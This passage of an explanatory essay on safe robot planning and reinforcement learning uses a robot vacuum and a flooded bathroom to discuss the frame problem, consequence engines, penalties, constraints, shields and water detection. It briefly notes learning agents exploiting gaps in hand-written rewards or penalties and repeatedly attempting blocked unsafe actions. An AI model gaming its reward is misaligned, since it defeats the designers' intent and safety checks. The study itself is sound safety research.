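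The puddle in front of the charger is harder to judge. Stopping may well be right, since the owner can recharge a flat battery but may not be able to repair a shorted circuit board. The robot can do better than stopping if its model includes the depth of water it can safely cross, or an action for alerting the owner. If crossing carries only a small risk, someone has to decide whether a full battery is worth that risk, because true-or-false facts cannot settle the question.

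Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent is the sole cause of change, that its information about the starting situation is complete and correct, and that every action has a fully predictable result. A washing machine that overflows by itself violates the first assumption. To handle it, the planner would need to represent events and their timing, for example that the machine will overflow in 5 minutes and that the room takes 10 minutes to clean. It could then use the general law to predict a short circuit halfway through the cleaning. A simpler fix is a rule to stay out while the machine is running. The robot would clean a little less on washing days, but many engineers would probably prefer this rule.

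In the last variant, somebody has carried the robot into the wet room, so a ban on entering comes too late. The danger begins when somebody switches it on. If the designers add an action "switch on", with the effect "powered", the general law can predict the damage. The prediction would have to run outside the robot, perhaps in the phone app, because the robot's own computer is off. The designers must also define "powered" carefully, because a robot that is switched off still contains a battery, and some of its circuits may still be live.

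The model's advantage is that these additions combine. Once it contains both sealed robots and buckets, it predicts that a sealed robot next to a full bucket will cause a wet floor and keep working, although nobody wrote an entry for that case. Five yes-or-no circumstances produce 32 combinations, and a set of rules has to give the right answer in all of them. One rule may cover many combinations, but somebody has to check that the rules do not conflict. The model needs roughly one entry for each circumstance.

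Weld and Etzioni similarly argue against agents whose safety depends entirely on carefully designed reactions. The designers would have to redesign those reactions for every goal the agent might pursue and for every user with a different idea of harm. This matters less for a vacuum cleaner, which has one main goal, than for a general household robot.

### What stays the same

In the trace through the flat, the planner predicted that the robot would leave the hall and then assumed that the study was still dry, a fact that the model does not contain. The entry for leaving lists only a change of position, but in ordinary logic a list of changes does not imply that nothing else changes. The planner therefore could not strictly prove that the study was a safe route, because its information did not rule out that driving out of the hall floods the study.

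This is the *frame problem*, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with an object that somebody paints blue and then moves to the garden. A description of what painting and moving do doesn't prove that the object is still blue in the garden, because moving it might have changed its colour.

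The obvious remedy is to write a *frame axiom* for every fact that an action does not change. The example model has three actions and six kinds of fact that could change: the robot's position, open doors, power, short circuits, floods and cleaned rooms. That makes 18 pairs of action and fact. The actions as first written change the fact in four of these pairs, so the model needs at least 14 frame axioms. In general, *M* actions and *N* properties require almost *M* × *N* frame axioms. A household robot with 50 actions and 200 properties would need nearly 10,000, most of them as trivial as "cleaning the study does not open the bathroom door".

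Researchers wanted to replace these axioms with a single default, the *common sense law of inertia*, under which an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this default, because new information never removes a conclusion in classical logic, and a default conclusion must be withdrawn when an exception turns up. Researchers therefore developed logics that allow this. Early versions gave wrong answers even in simple stories, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved". Many planning languages have the default built in, and the trace through the study works with it.

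Inertia does not help with *indirect effects*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, which also moves any spoon in the cup. A program that updates only the facts directly involved in its goal will still list the spoon as being in the cupboard. A vacuum cleaner that pushes a bucket has the same problem with the water inside it.

Weld and Etzioni avoid the difficulty by banning general laws. In their planner, the description of each action must list everything it changes. They would not allow the law about sealed robots and live circuits, so the designers would have to add the possible short circuit separately to the descriptions of entering, pushing a bucket and switching on. This keeps the planner's calculations simple, because it has less to derive than it would with general laws, but the designers have to write more and can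 more easily forget something.

### Too few consequences or too many

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Dennett uses a story about three imaginary robots to show what can go wrong. The first, R1, has its spare battery on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. To save the battery, R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is also on the wagon and goes off. R1 had the information that the bomb was on the wagon but never inferred that moving the wagon would move the bomb too.

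The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which derives the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while it is working on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The designers then teach their third robot, R2D1, to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has found irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

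The vacuum cleaner could fail in the same ways. With R1's fault, it would predict a clean bathroom and miss the short circuit. With the faults of the other two robots, it would still be in the hall, working out whether cleaning affects the colour of the tiles, while the washing machine flooded the floor around it. A condition-action rule avoids the second kind of failure because it triggers an action without deriving any consequences.

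Telling a planner to consider only what is relevant does not solve the problem, because relevance depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup from the cupboard, the relevant result is that it can fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf is bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor calls this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". One reply is that people also overlook consequences, so a machine that stops early is no worse than they are. Fodor answers that this still leaves open where the machine should stop.

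The objection has much less force against a vacuum cleaner than against a robot with human-level abilities. Critics of classical AI concede its successes in narrow domains, where the designers can fix the relevant facts in advance. Cleaning floors is fairly narrow, and a few dozen kinds of fact might be enough. The cost is that the planner will consider buckets only if the designers thought of buckets. (Listing everything that might prevent an action from working is a separate difficulty, known as the *qualification problem*.)

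Dennett calls the designers' job the *installation problem* and divides it into choosing the information and choosing a format that lets the machine use it quickly enough. Choosing between a rule and a model is a choice of format, and with either one the designers must still supply the information about buckets.

### Acting on incomplete information

The planner in the flat was given the location of the flooded room, but a real robot may have only indirect evidence. *FLUX* (Thielscher, 2004) describes a method for programming robots with incomplete information and demonstrates it with a simulated cleaning robot. The robot empties waste bins in an office building in the evening and must not disturb anyone working late. Its light sensor responds when any neighbouring room is occupied, but does not indicate which one.

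The floor is a grid of 5 by 5 squares, and the robot can clean, turn or move forward. In Thielscher's example, it starts in the south-west corner and moves north. On the third square it senses light, which could come from the office to the north or the one to the east. It goes back one square, turns east and moves into the hallway. This hallway square also borders the eastern office, but the robot senses no light here. The eastern office must therefore be empty. The light came from the northern office, so the robot knows that office is occupied without opening its door.

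A vacuum cleaner with a suitable damp sensor could locate a flooded room in the same way. It would need a rule that dampness comes from a neighbouring wet room, just as Thielscher's robot has a definition of where light comes from.

The robot enters a square only if it *knows* that nobody is there. In FLUX, a robot knows something if it is true in every state that fits the robot's information. This rule is stricter than letting the robot enter any room not proven to be occupied. At the end of the run, the robot has identified all four occupied offices and emptied every other bin except one. It skipped an empty corner office because it had sensed light on both neighbouring squares and could not rule out that some of the light came from that office. Thielscher reports that one can prove the robot always returns home and, as long as its sensor works, never enters an occupied office.

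FLUX combines a ban with a model. The control program bans entering occupied offices, and the model is used to work out which rooms the ban covers. Occupied offices are not in the preconditions for moving forward, and the model predicts no harm from entering one. A similar combination could be sensible for the flooded bathroom, with a simple rule against entering any room that might be wet and a model to work out which rooms those are.

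Thielscher also addresses reasoning time. After each action, FLUX updates the facts that the action changes and leaves the rest of its stored description unchanged. He compared it with a version of GOLOG, an older robot programming language, that answers each question by tracing back through all previous actions. GOLOG slowed down during the run. FLUX's reasoning time grows only in proportion to the size of its description, partly because it does not search for every valid conclusion. A missed conclusion may leave a bin unemptied, but it cannot send the robot into an occupied office, because the robot enters an office only after proving that it is unoccupied.

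### Simulating an action before taking it

A robot can also predict consequences by running a simulation. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and his colleagues built robots with a *consequence engine*, an internal simulator that contains copies of the robot, its controller and its surroundings. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) connect this idea to Dennett's distinction between *Skinnerian* creatures, which learn by physically trying out actions if they survive, and *Popperian* creatures, which first try actions in an internal model and discard the bad ones.

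The engine simulates each of the robot's possible next actions in turn, along with the movements of everything else nearby, and checks the result against a definition of safety. Every action starts with a score for how well it serves the robot's task. If the simulation shows danger, the engine subtracts a penalty so large (typically 100 times the highest score) that the robot will choose any safe action instead. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes the engine as a kind of governor. It runs alongside the normal controller, and the robot can still operate without it.

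Blum and colleagues tested the engine in a corridor. A small wheeled robot had to get from one end to the other while five others moved about at random, avoiding obstacles but not otherwise responding to it. An action counted as safe if no other robot came within 22 centimetres. For comparison, the robot also made the trip using only a simple reaction to nearby obstacles, which is close to a condition-action rule.

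Winfield gives the results in a 2018 post on the robotics website Robohub, also called *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots*. The team made 88 runs in simulation and 54 with real robots. When the robot used simple reactions, another robot was too close to it for about 20 per cent of the running time on average. With the consequence engine, that average fell to zero, but the robot took slightly longer and drove slightly further. It ran 8 to 10 internal simulations at each time step.

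Better prediction may not account for all of this large improvement. Blum and colleagues deliberately set the safety distance much longer than the range of the robots' infrared sensors. The reactive robot probably relied on those sensors, in which case it could not detect another robot until the two were already closer than the safety distance. The robot with the engine received every robot's exact position from an external motion-capture system. Blum and colleagues also wrote the models of the corridor and the other robots by hand, and they present the experiment as a proof of concept.

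Another experiment shows what happens when the model is wrong. Two robots, each with a consequence engine, approached each other, and each predicted that the other would keep going straight. In four runs out of five they passed without difficulty. In the other run, both turned into each other's path at the same moment and had to manoeuvre before they could pass, as two people on a pavement sometimes do. The mistake was harmless, and the robots could correct it half a second later using their new positions. A vacuum cleaner that wrongly predicts that a flooded floor is safe might be damaged before it can correct its mistake.

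A simulator needs no frame axioms, because it changes only what its programmed physics changes. A simulated bucket also spills its water without a separate entry for every action that might tip it. But the programmers must still include the hazard, as in a training simulator, and the simulation must run far enough ahead. *Experiments in artificial culture*, which describes later work with the engine, gives typical figures of 30 possible actions, each simulated for 10 seconds, with the whole cycle repeating every half-second. Ten seconds is long enough to avoid a collision in a corridor. A robot that takes 10 minutes to clean a laundry room would need to simulate about 60 times as far ahead to predict, before it goes in, that the washing machine will overflow while it is inside.

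## How a known danger changes the choice of action

When its owner sends it to the flooded bathroom, a robot vacuum can predict that it will short-circuit and still drive in. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to make danger affect the choices of an agent that learns from rewards. Designers can subtract points for damage (a penalty), limit a separate measure of damage (a constraint), or block dangerous actions before the robot carries them out (a shield).

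### The choice as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually define all three for a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It has five parts, written (S, A, T, r, γ):

- S is the set of states.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step.
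- γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts only γᵗ times its face value.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities in T depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the robot got there. T is the robot's action model with probabilities attached. With the invented figures, entering the flooded bathroom leads to "broken" with probability 0.9 and to "in the bathroom, working" with probability 0.1. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

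maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

In its basic form, the process assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. A robot that is unsure whether the bathroom is flooded can treat the probability of a flood, *p*, as part of the state. Its sensors have to supply that probability.

### What a penalty buys

A penalty leaves this aim unchanged and subtracts a number C from the reward for any step on which the robot breaks. Suppose that cleaning the room earns R points, that the robot earns them only if it survives, and that staying out earns nothing. The robot breaks with probability 0.9*p*, so entering pays when

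(1 − 0.9*p*) × R − 0.9*p* × C > 0, which means *p* < R / (0.9(R + C)).

For R = 10 and C = 1,000, the threshold is 10/909, or about 1.1 per cent. If floods affect 1 room visit in 1,000, *p* is 0.1 per cent for a room with no sign of water, so the robot goes in, with an expected gain of about 9 points. It turns round only if evidence of water makes a flood at least about 11 times as likely. That seems reasonable, because a robot that refused a risk of 0.1 per cent would never clean anything.

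Suppose someone sets C at 5. For an ordinary room, the threshold rises to 74 per cent. If the robot is certain that the room is flooded, entering is worth 0.1R − 4.5 points, which is positive when R exceeds 45. An owner could easily cause this by marking the bathroom as a priority in an app that multiplies the reward for priority rooms by five. The robot would then enter for an expected gain of half a point, even though it has correctly identified the water and correctly predicted a 90 per cent chance of breaking.

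Even with a larger penalty, a high enough reward can make a flooded room attractive. With C at 1,000, a room that is certain to be flooded becomes attractive at 9,000 points, and in general at nine times the penalty. Designers can avoid this by tying the penalty to the largest reward the robot could get, as Winfield and his colleagues did in the consequence engine, but they then have to know what that reward is.

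A robot that plans far enough ahead might not need a separate penalty, because it already counts the rooms it will never clean if it breaks. At 10 points per room and a discount factor of 0.99, those rooms are worth 990 points, close to the 1,000 in the example. If someone lowers the factor to 0.9, perhaps to make learning faster, the rooms are worth only 90 points and the entry threshold rises to about 11 per cent. The robot then takes ten times the risk, although the discount factor has no obvious connection with water. Even with a well-chosen factor, the value of the lost rooms does not include the price of a new robot, which a penalty could add.

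All of this assumes that the robot can predict the penalty without first breaking. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe further weaknesses. A hand-written reward may leave out a detail that the agent then exploits, and an agent trained on a correct reward can still act unsafely in situations unlike its training. They still see much potential in such methods where unsafe actions do no major damage, because the designers need no explicit model of the danger.

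### A limit on the average

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps damage out of the reward. It adds a cost function c and a limit d:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

For the vacuum cleaner, the cost might be 1 when the robot breaks and 0 otherwise. One visit then has an expected cost of 0.9*p*. With d = 0.01, a robot that either always or never enters such a room may enter if *p* is at most 1.1 per cent. This threshold is almost the same as before, but it no longer depends on R. The constraint works like a penalty of 99 times the reward, however large the reward becomes.

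However, d limits only the average cost, as SOOPER's safety budget does, and a policy may choose actions at random. A robot that enters a certainly flooded bathroom one time in 90 has an expected cost of 0.9/90, which is exactly 0.01. The constraint permits this, and a robot that maximises reward will enter that often unless something else in its reward discourages it.

The table treats each visit as a separate problem. The robot in the last column has a limit but no penalty.

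| Room | Penalty of 1,000 | Penalty of 5 | Average cost of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of water (*p* = 0.1%), reward 10 | Enters | Enters | Enters |
| Possibly flooded (*p* = 2%), reward 10 | Stays out | Enters | Enters 5 times in 9 |
| Certainly flooded, reward 10 | Stays out | Stays out | Enters 1 time in 90 |
| Certainly flooded, reward 50 | Stays out | Enters | Enters 1 time in 90 |
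| Certainly flooded, reward 10,000 | Enters | Enters | Enters 1 time in 90 |

A limit of zero would prevent the one entry in 90, but it would also keep the robot out of every room that has any chance of being flooded. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb conditions are effectively constraints with a limit of zero, and their planner could use them because it had complete and correct information.

The designers must also choose the period over which to add up costs. A limit of 0.01 per visit is lenient for a robot that makes 1,825 visits a year. If the same limit applied to the whole year, the robot could enter only about 11 rooms without checking them for water.

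Other versions limit the probability of a violation, or the average over the worst outcomes. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) object in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that such methods reduce visits to unsafe states without eliminating them. They note that even methods that train a separate estimator of risk need examples of unsafe steps to train it.

### Building a shield

A shield checks each action separately and does not weigh it against a reward. Krasowski and colleagues define a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the program has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The robot carries out the action if φ is 1; otherwise, the shield substitutes an action for which φ is 1. The function may reject a safe action, but it must never approve an unsafe one.

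Suppose a row of tiles leads from the hall to a puddle, numbered by their distance from the water, so that tile 0 is under water. Tiles 1 and 2 are soapy, and a robot on either may slide one tile towards the water whatever it does. From tile 3 onwards the floor is dry and the robot goes where it steers. Koenighofer and colleagues' procedure would build a shield for this robot as follows.

1. Write down the safety rule, here "never be on a flooded tile". It does not mention cleaning.
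2. Build a model that contains only what matters for this rule, such as the tiles, the soap and the robot's movements. Leaving out the dirt and the cleaning schedule makes the model much smaller.
3. Replace chance with an opponent. Wherever the robot might slip, assume that an adversary decides whether it does.
4. Mark the states that break the rule. In this case that is tile 0.
5. Work backwards. Mark every state in which the opponent can force the robot into a marked state whatever the robot does, and repeat until a pass adds nothing new. The first pass marks tile 1 and the second marks tile 2. The third adds nothing, because a robot on tile 3 can stop or reverse.
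6. For each unmarked state, list the actions that lead only to unmarked states, whatever the opponent does. On tile 3 the robot may stop or reverse but not go forward.

The shield therefore stops the robot on tile 3, although tile 2 is dry. Tiles 1 and 2 are what Hans and colleagues call supercritical. A condition-action rule against entering water would have let the robot drive onto the soap. The backward search's computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but models of realistic surroundings can be enormous. Koenighofer and colleagues report that current shielding methods can handle billions of states but that real applications may need far more.

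The shield can act before or after the robot chooses. In *masking*, the robot picks from a list of permitted actions. In *replacement*, the robot can propose any action, and the shield replaces an unsafe one with a random safe action or a fixed fallback such as braking. In *projection*, the shield replaces it with the most similar safe action. If the robot is half a metre from the soap and proposes to drive a metre forward, projection would shorten the move to just under half a metre, whereas replacement might turn the robot round.

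### What the guarantee assumes

With a shield, the robot provably never reaches a marked state, during training or afterwards. It starts in an unmarked state, which has at least one permitted action. Every permitted action leads to another unmarked state, which also has a permitted action, and so on for as long as the robot runs.

This proof is about the model, so the model must allow for everything that the real robot and floor might do. If the designers forgot the soap, the shield would let the robot drive onto tile 2. The error in the robot's estimate of its state must also have known bounds. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a robot out of states marked as collisions but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. A shield would let the vacuum cleaner drive into a flooded bathroom if its camera had classified the room as dry.

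The robot must also have a safe action to choose. If the opponent could flood any tile at any moment, every state would be marked, even the dock, and the designers could not build a shield. They have to restrict what the opponent can do, for instance by assuming that water starts near pipes and spreads by at most one tile per step. The guarantee would then not cover a burst pipe in an unexpected place.

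The alternative is to keep the probabilities and accept some risk. A *probabilistic shield* allows an action if, after taking it, the robot could still keep its chance of reaching an unsafe state within the next *h* steps at or below a threshold ε. The number of steps must be finite because even a very rare accident becomes practically certain over unlimited time.

Such a shield has a loophole, which Koenighofer and colleagues illustrate with a small example. At every step, the shield checks whether the robot could be careful from then on, but it ignores the risks the robot has already taken. With ε at 1 per cent, the vacuum cleaner could enter one room after another at a risk of 0.9 per cent each, and only about 40 per cent of robots would survive 100 such rooms. A shield that counted past risks would close the loophole, but it is hard to compute and would also restrict a robot for risks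 it had already survived.

### Water in the gridworlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the problem on a robot that, like the vacuum cleaner, is not waterproof. The paper presents a set of small test worlds, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares. In one of them, the robot has to cross an island to a goal. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. If it steps into the water, it breaks and the episode ends. The environment gives the robot its distance from the nearest water at every step, and the robot is supposed to keep that distance above zero, even while it is learning.

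Leike and colleagues trained two general-purpose learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They repeated the training with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. The distance to the water was available throughout, but neither algorithm used it because neither had a mechanism for treating it as a limit.

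Another test world from Leike and colleagues shows how narrow a lesson learned from rewards can be. Agents learned to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and the researchers then moved the bridge by one square. In the new layout, Rainbow scored −72.5 on average and A2C scored −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. They had apparently learned a route rather than a general rule about lava. A shield computed from the map would have blocked the steps into the lava, but only if someone had first updated the map to show the new layout.

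In 2017, Leike and colleagues had seen little work that combined safe exploration with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks choose the actions. They suggested asking people about hypothetical situations, and Leike and Reddy's ReQueST did this two years later. Koenighofer and colleagues date the first papers on shielded reinforcement learning to 2018. Krasowski and colleagues later searched for methods with hard guarantees during both training and use, and identified 47 papers among 620 results.

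### How cautious shields are

A shield can prevent accidents without making a robot too cautious to be useful. In one of two delivery-drone simulations by Koenighofer and colleagues, the drone had to avoid buildings and a second drone, which their shield treated as actively trying to collide with it. Averaged over five runs, the unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one. But the shielded drone never broke the safety rule, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time because the shield handled the hardest part of the problem.

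The other simulation had wind, which could push the drone off course with a probability of 5 per cent at each square. The researchers used probabilistic shields that looked 20 steps ahead, with ε set at 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The results support the objection for the strictest of the three:

| Shield | Route learned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest and narrowest, close to the buildings | Lower than with ε = 0.03 or 0.05 |
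| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, slightly further from them | Highest |
| ε = 0 | Longest, around the building | Lower than with ε = 0.03 or 0.05 |

Lower thresholds also led to fewer violations. The two shields that allowed some risk still produced faster learning and more reward than no shield, so caution does not always reduce performance. A similar effect is plausible for the vacuum cleaner. A shield with zero tolerance would keep it out of any room that might be wet, while a small tolerance would let it do most of its work. However, the experiments used small simulated grids, and in both cases the designers knew the rules exactly.

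### Whether agents come to depend on the shield

Suppose the shield stops the robot at the door of the flooded bathroom and sends it back to the hall, where it earns points for cleaning. If the learning program credits those points to the action the robot proposed, the robot will learn to keep trying to enter the bathroom. The shield will keep it dry but will have to stop it every time.

Krasowski and colleagues measured how often this happens. They compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks (balancing a pendulum upright and steadying a drone that moves in a vertical plane). They used five learning algorithms, two of which were versions of the same algorithm, with ten random seeds each. Every method used the same set of verified safe states. For replacement and projection, the *intervention rate* was the share of steps on which the safety check changed the action.

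The unshielded agents broke the safety rule, sometimes even after they had finished improving, but none of the shielded agents did. On the drone task, replacement with random safe actions earned the most reward on average and intervened less than projection. This is surprising because projection stays closest to the agent's chosen action. However, projection moves every unsafe action to the edge of the safe range, which often leaves little room for the next action, and small numerical errors sometimes left it with no solution. Masking worked well where the agent chose from a short list of actions. For continuous quantities such as thrust, Krasowski and colleagues had only a simple version of masking, which had mixed results on the drone.

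How the agent learned from an intervention made a large difference. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield chose, which would prevent the mistake at the bathroom door. In the benchmark, this helped with projection but made replacement worse. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a replacement is often an action the agent would hardly ever have chosen, and some algorithms are designed to learn from the agent's own choices.

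A simpler method credited the reward to the proposed action but subtracted a fixed penalty whenever the check rejected that action. It gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate with both replacement and projection, and its agents outperformed the average unshielded agent. So dependence on the shield is real, but it varies greatly with the training method. Krasowski and colleagues caution that other tasks may need a more carefully chosen penalty, and that an agent might find a way to exploit it.

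The combination suits the flooded bathroom because, with the shield in place, the size of the penalty matters much less. If a designer sets the penalty at 5 by mistake, the robot may waste time at the bathroom door, but the shield will keep it from driving in. If the penalty is far too high, the robot may avoid the door even when the bathroom is dry. Either mistake leaves some cleaning undone but does not damage the robot. The shield has to stay in place after training, though, because it guarantees safety only while it checks the agent's actions.

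### Learning only from safe behaviour

Lim and colleagues want the agent to avoid every unsafe state during training. Their method begins with a *behaviour policy* that stays within safe states. This policy need not be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to learn. The agent then uses a form of *Q-learning*, which estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that would follow from taking action a in state s.

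An agent that has never been in the water has no data on what happens there, so ordinary Q-learning may greatly overestimate the value of driving in. Lim and colleagues therefore pull the estimates towards the behaviour policy. In the resulting policy, the probability of each action is proportional to

(its probability under the behaviour policy) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ),

where λ is a positive number that sets how closely the agent must follow the behaviour policy. Among the safe actions, the agent prefers those with high estimates. An action that the behaviour policy never takes would have probability zero, however high its estimate.

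In practice the ban is not quite absolute. To keep the formula well defined, Lim and colleagues mix a small share of uniformly random choice into the behaviour policy when they calculate the estimates, though not when they collect data. If that share is 1 per cent and the robot can either enter the bathroom or turn round, entering has a weight of 0.005 and turning round a weight of 0.995. If an error then puts the estimate for entering more than about 5.3λ above the estimate for turning round, entering becomes the more likely choice. A large error can therefore overcome the ban, much as a large reward can overcome a penalty. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation allows a small probability of visiting unsafe states.

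The method was tested on FrozenLake, a 4-by-4 grid with holes in the ice. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses nothing for falling into a hole. In one version, the knowledge of the holes came from a handwritten behaviour policy that gave zero probability to any action leading into one. In another, the program learned the policy from recordings of safe runs. Over five random seeds, both the new method and ordinary Q-learning reached the goal more often than the behaviour policy they had learned from. The new method learned faster and more consistently, and it gave lower values to squares near the holes, which ordinary Q-learning tended to overvalue.

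The other test was CartPole, in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. Lim and colleagues counted a lean of more than 9 degrees as unsafe and based the behaviour policies on a conventional controller. They compared their method with up to six others in six settings. Where agents got the full score, the new method kept the pole closest to upright. But in the two most restrictive settings it was too cautious and scored poorly, which Lim and colleagues attribute to an imperfect estimate of the behaviour policy. Some of the other methods did better there because they could extrapolate beyond the recorded actions. A vacuum cleaner that extrapolates might find a quicker route around the sofa, but it might also drive into a flooded bathroom.

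## Recognising a flooded room

A penalty, a constraint or a shield keeps the robot out of a flooded bathroom only if the robot has classified it as flooded. "Flooded" is a word in the designers' rule, but the robot receives only numbers from its sensors, such as the strength of an infrared reflection or the brightness of a pixel. Somebody has to write or train a program that turns those numbers into the fact flooded(bathroom), or a probability that it is true.

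The designers also have to define "flooded". A few drops beside the bath don't count, and neither does the damp film left by a robot that mops. The designers might settle on water more than 2 millimetres deep, but an ordinary robot vacuum is unlikely to carry a depth gauge, so they have to choose a sign of flooding that it can measure. Because the rule then depends on that sign, the robot will drive into a real flood that lacks it and avoid a dry room where something harmless produces it.

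### The cliff sensor

Robot vacuums already detect one comparable hazard, the top of a staircase, with a cheap part called a *cliff sensor*. The patent *Robot obstacle detection system*, on Google Patents, describes one. An emitter on the underside of the robot shines a narrow infrared beam at the floor at an angle, and a detector beside it points at the floor from the opposite angle. The beam and the detector's field of view cross only in a small region, at the height where the floor should be. A floor at that height reflects the light into the detector. If the floor is lower, the beam and the field of view overlap less on its surface, so the detector receives less light. When the amount of light falls below a preset threshold, the robot turns away.

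Here the designers have decided that too little reflected light means "cliff". The robot has to cross ledges of up to five eighths of an inch (16 millimetres), such as door thresholds, so they define a cliff by aiming the beam and the detector to stop overlapping at about the depth the robot can no longer manage.

A dark floor can also weaken the reflection. The inventors set the threshold so that the darkest floor material available still registers at the normal distance, but an even darker rug could register as a drop. Sunlight is a problem because it contains infrared light too. The patent therefore describes a beam that flickers several thousand times a second and a detector tuned to that frequency, which also reduces interference from remote controls and fluorescent lamps.

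Evidently, some robots lack this or it does not work on them. *My Robot Vacuum Cleaner is Afraid of Sunshine*, by Terence Eden, describes a £130 machine that stopped in a patch of sunlight on a level floor and reported a cliff fault. It would not move until he nudged it into the shade. One of his readers had a robot that kept getting stuck in the living room because its sensors registered a textured carpet as the top of the stairs. The household taped over the sensors, which stopped the false alarms but also removed any protection from real stairs.

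A cliff sensor would probably fail to detect a flood, because a floor under a few millimetres of water still has a reflecting surface at about the expected height. The patent's design is also meant to work on both shiny and matt floors.

### Cameras and moisture sensors

A camera gives the robot more information. Dyson (2026) says that advanced robots can light the floor ahead, identify different types of spill and adjust their cleaning to suit. Because these robots are meant to clean spills, recognising liquid brings them towards it. To stay out of a flood, a robot would also need to estimate how much liquid there is. Dyson also says that even the best robots may struggle with transparent or reflective objects, and clean, still water is both. The company gives no detection rates.

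A moisture sensor can detect water without recognising what it looks like. The simplest kind is a pair of metal contacts a few millimetres apart. When tap water bridges them, a small current flows, so the sensor relies on the same conductivity that lets water ruin the circuit board. But the contacts have to touch the water, so they would need to sit low at the front of the robot, well ahead of any opening, and the robot would have to stop within a few centimetres. A separate sensor on the bathroom floor could warn the robot much earlier, but only if the water reached the spot where the owner had put it.

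### How larger vehicles detect water

For more than twenty years, engineers have studied how driverless ground vehicles can detect water, partly for a reason that also applies to the vacuum cleaner. In *Daytime Water Detection by Fusing Multiple Cues for Autonomous Off-Road Navigation*, Rankin, Matthies and Huertas (2004) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory point out that deep water can damage the electronics of a vehicle that is not watertight. They add that the lasers such vehicles use to measure distance often get no reflection from standing water.

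A 2006 NASA technical brief proposes treating a missing reflection as evidence of water. To a cliff sensor, a missing reflection means a drop, so the same reading can indicate either hazard. A later JPL system, described in Tech Briefs, distinguishes them by checking the edge of the gap. Still water is flat, so a gap with a level edge may be a pond. The vehicle slows down as it approaches and looks for further evidence.

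Water is also hard to recognise with a camera because it has no fixed appearance. In one photograph of two puddles, Rankin and colleagues identify bright patches that reflect the sky, dark patches in shadow, and reflections of near and distant plants. They wrote a separate test for each of several signs of water, and the table gives the main ones.

| Sign of water | Test | What else can trigger it |
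|---|---|---|
| Reflected sky | The pixels are bright and have little colour | Snow, white rocks, overexposed images |
| Smooth surface | Brightness hardly varies within a small square of pixels | Smooth dirt roads, sky, vegetation |
| Reflected objects | A pair of cameras places the object below ground level | Low branches, vegetation |

The program counts the colour and smoothness signs as water only when both are present, but a reflected object below ground level is enough by itself. These tests are hand-coded knowledge of how water looks, whereas the robot's action model describes what water does. The tests depend heavily on where the examples came from. The researchers set the colour thresholds from seven outdoor images, and a dry, white, evenly lit bathroom floor could well pass both the colour and smoothness tests because it is bright, colourless and smooth.

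Reflections can hide water as well as reveal it. In NASA's pictures of a reservoir near Denver, the program labelled all the water correctly when the surface was rippled, but when it was still, the program classified the water that reflected trees as vegetation. The driverless taxi company Waymo (2022) also lists reflections from wet roads among the ways weather affects its cars' sensors.

A robot vacuum cleaner looking at a flooded floor would see little except reflections, because its camera is so low. From 8 centimetres above the floor, it views a spot 1 metre away at about 85 degrees from the vertical, and water reflects far more strongly at that angle than from directly above. The camera would see the side of the bath reflected upside down in the flood, and quite possibly in polished tiles too.

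One way to tell water from other surfaces uses *polarisation*, the tendency of reflected light waves to vibrate mainly in one direction. Nguyen, Milford and Mahony (2017), in *3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras*, mounted two cameras on a car, fitted them with polarising filters at right angles to each other, and compared the images. On a country road, their program labelled 97 per cent of the pixels correctly and found 86 per cent of the water, but only 38 per cent of the pixels it labelled as water were water.

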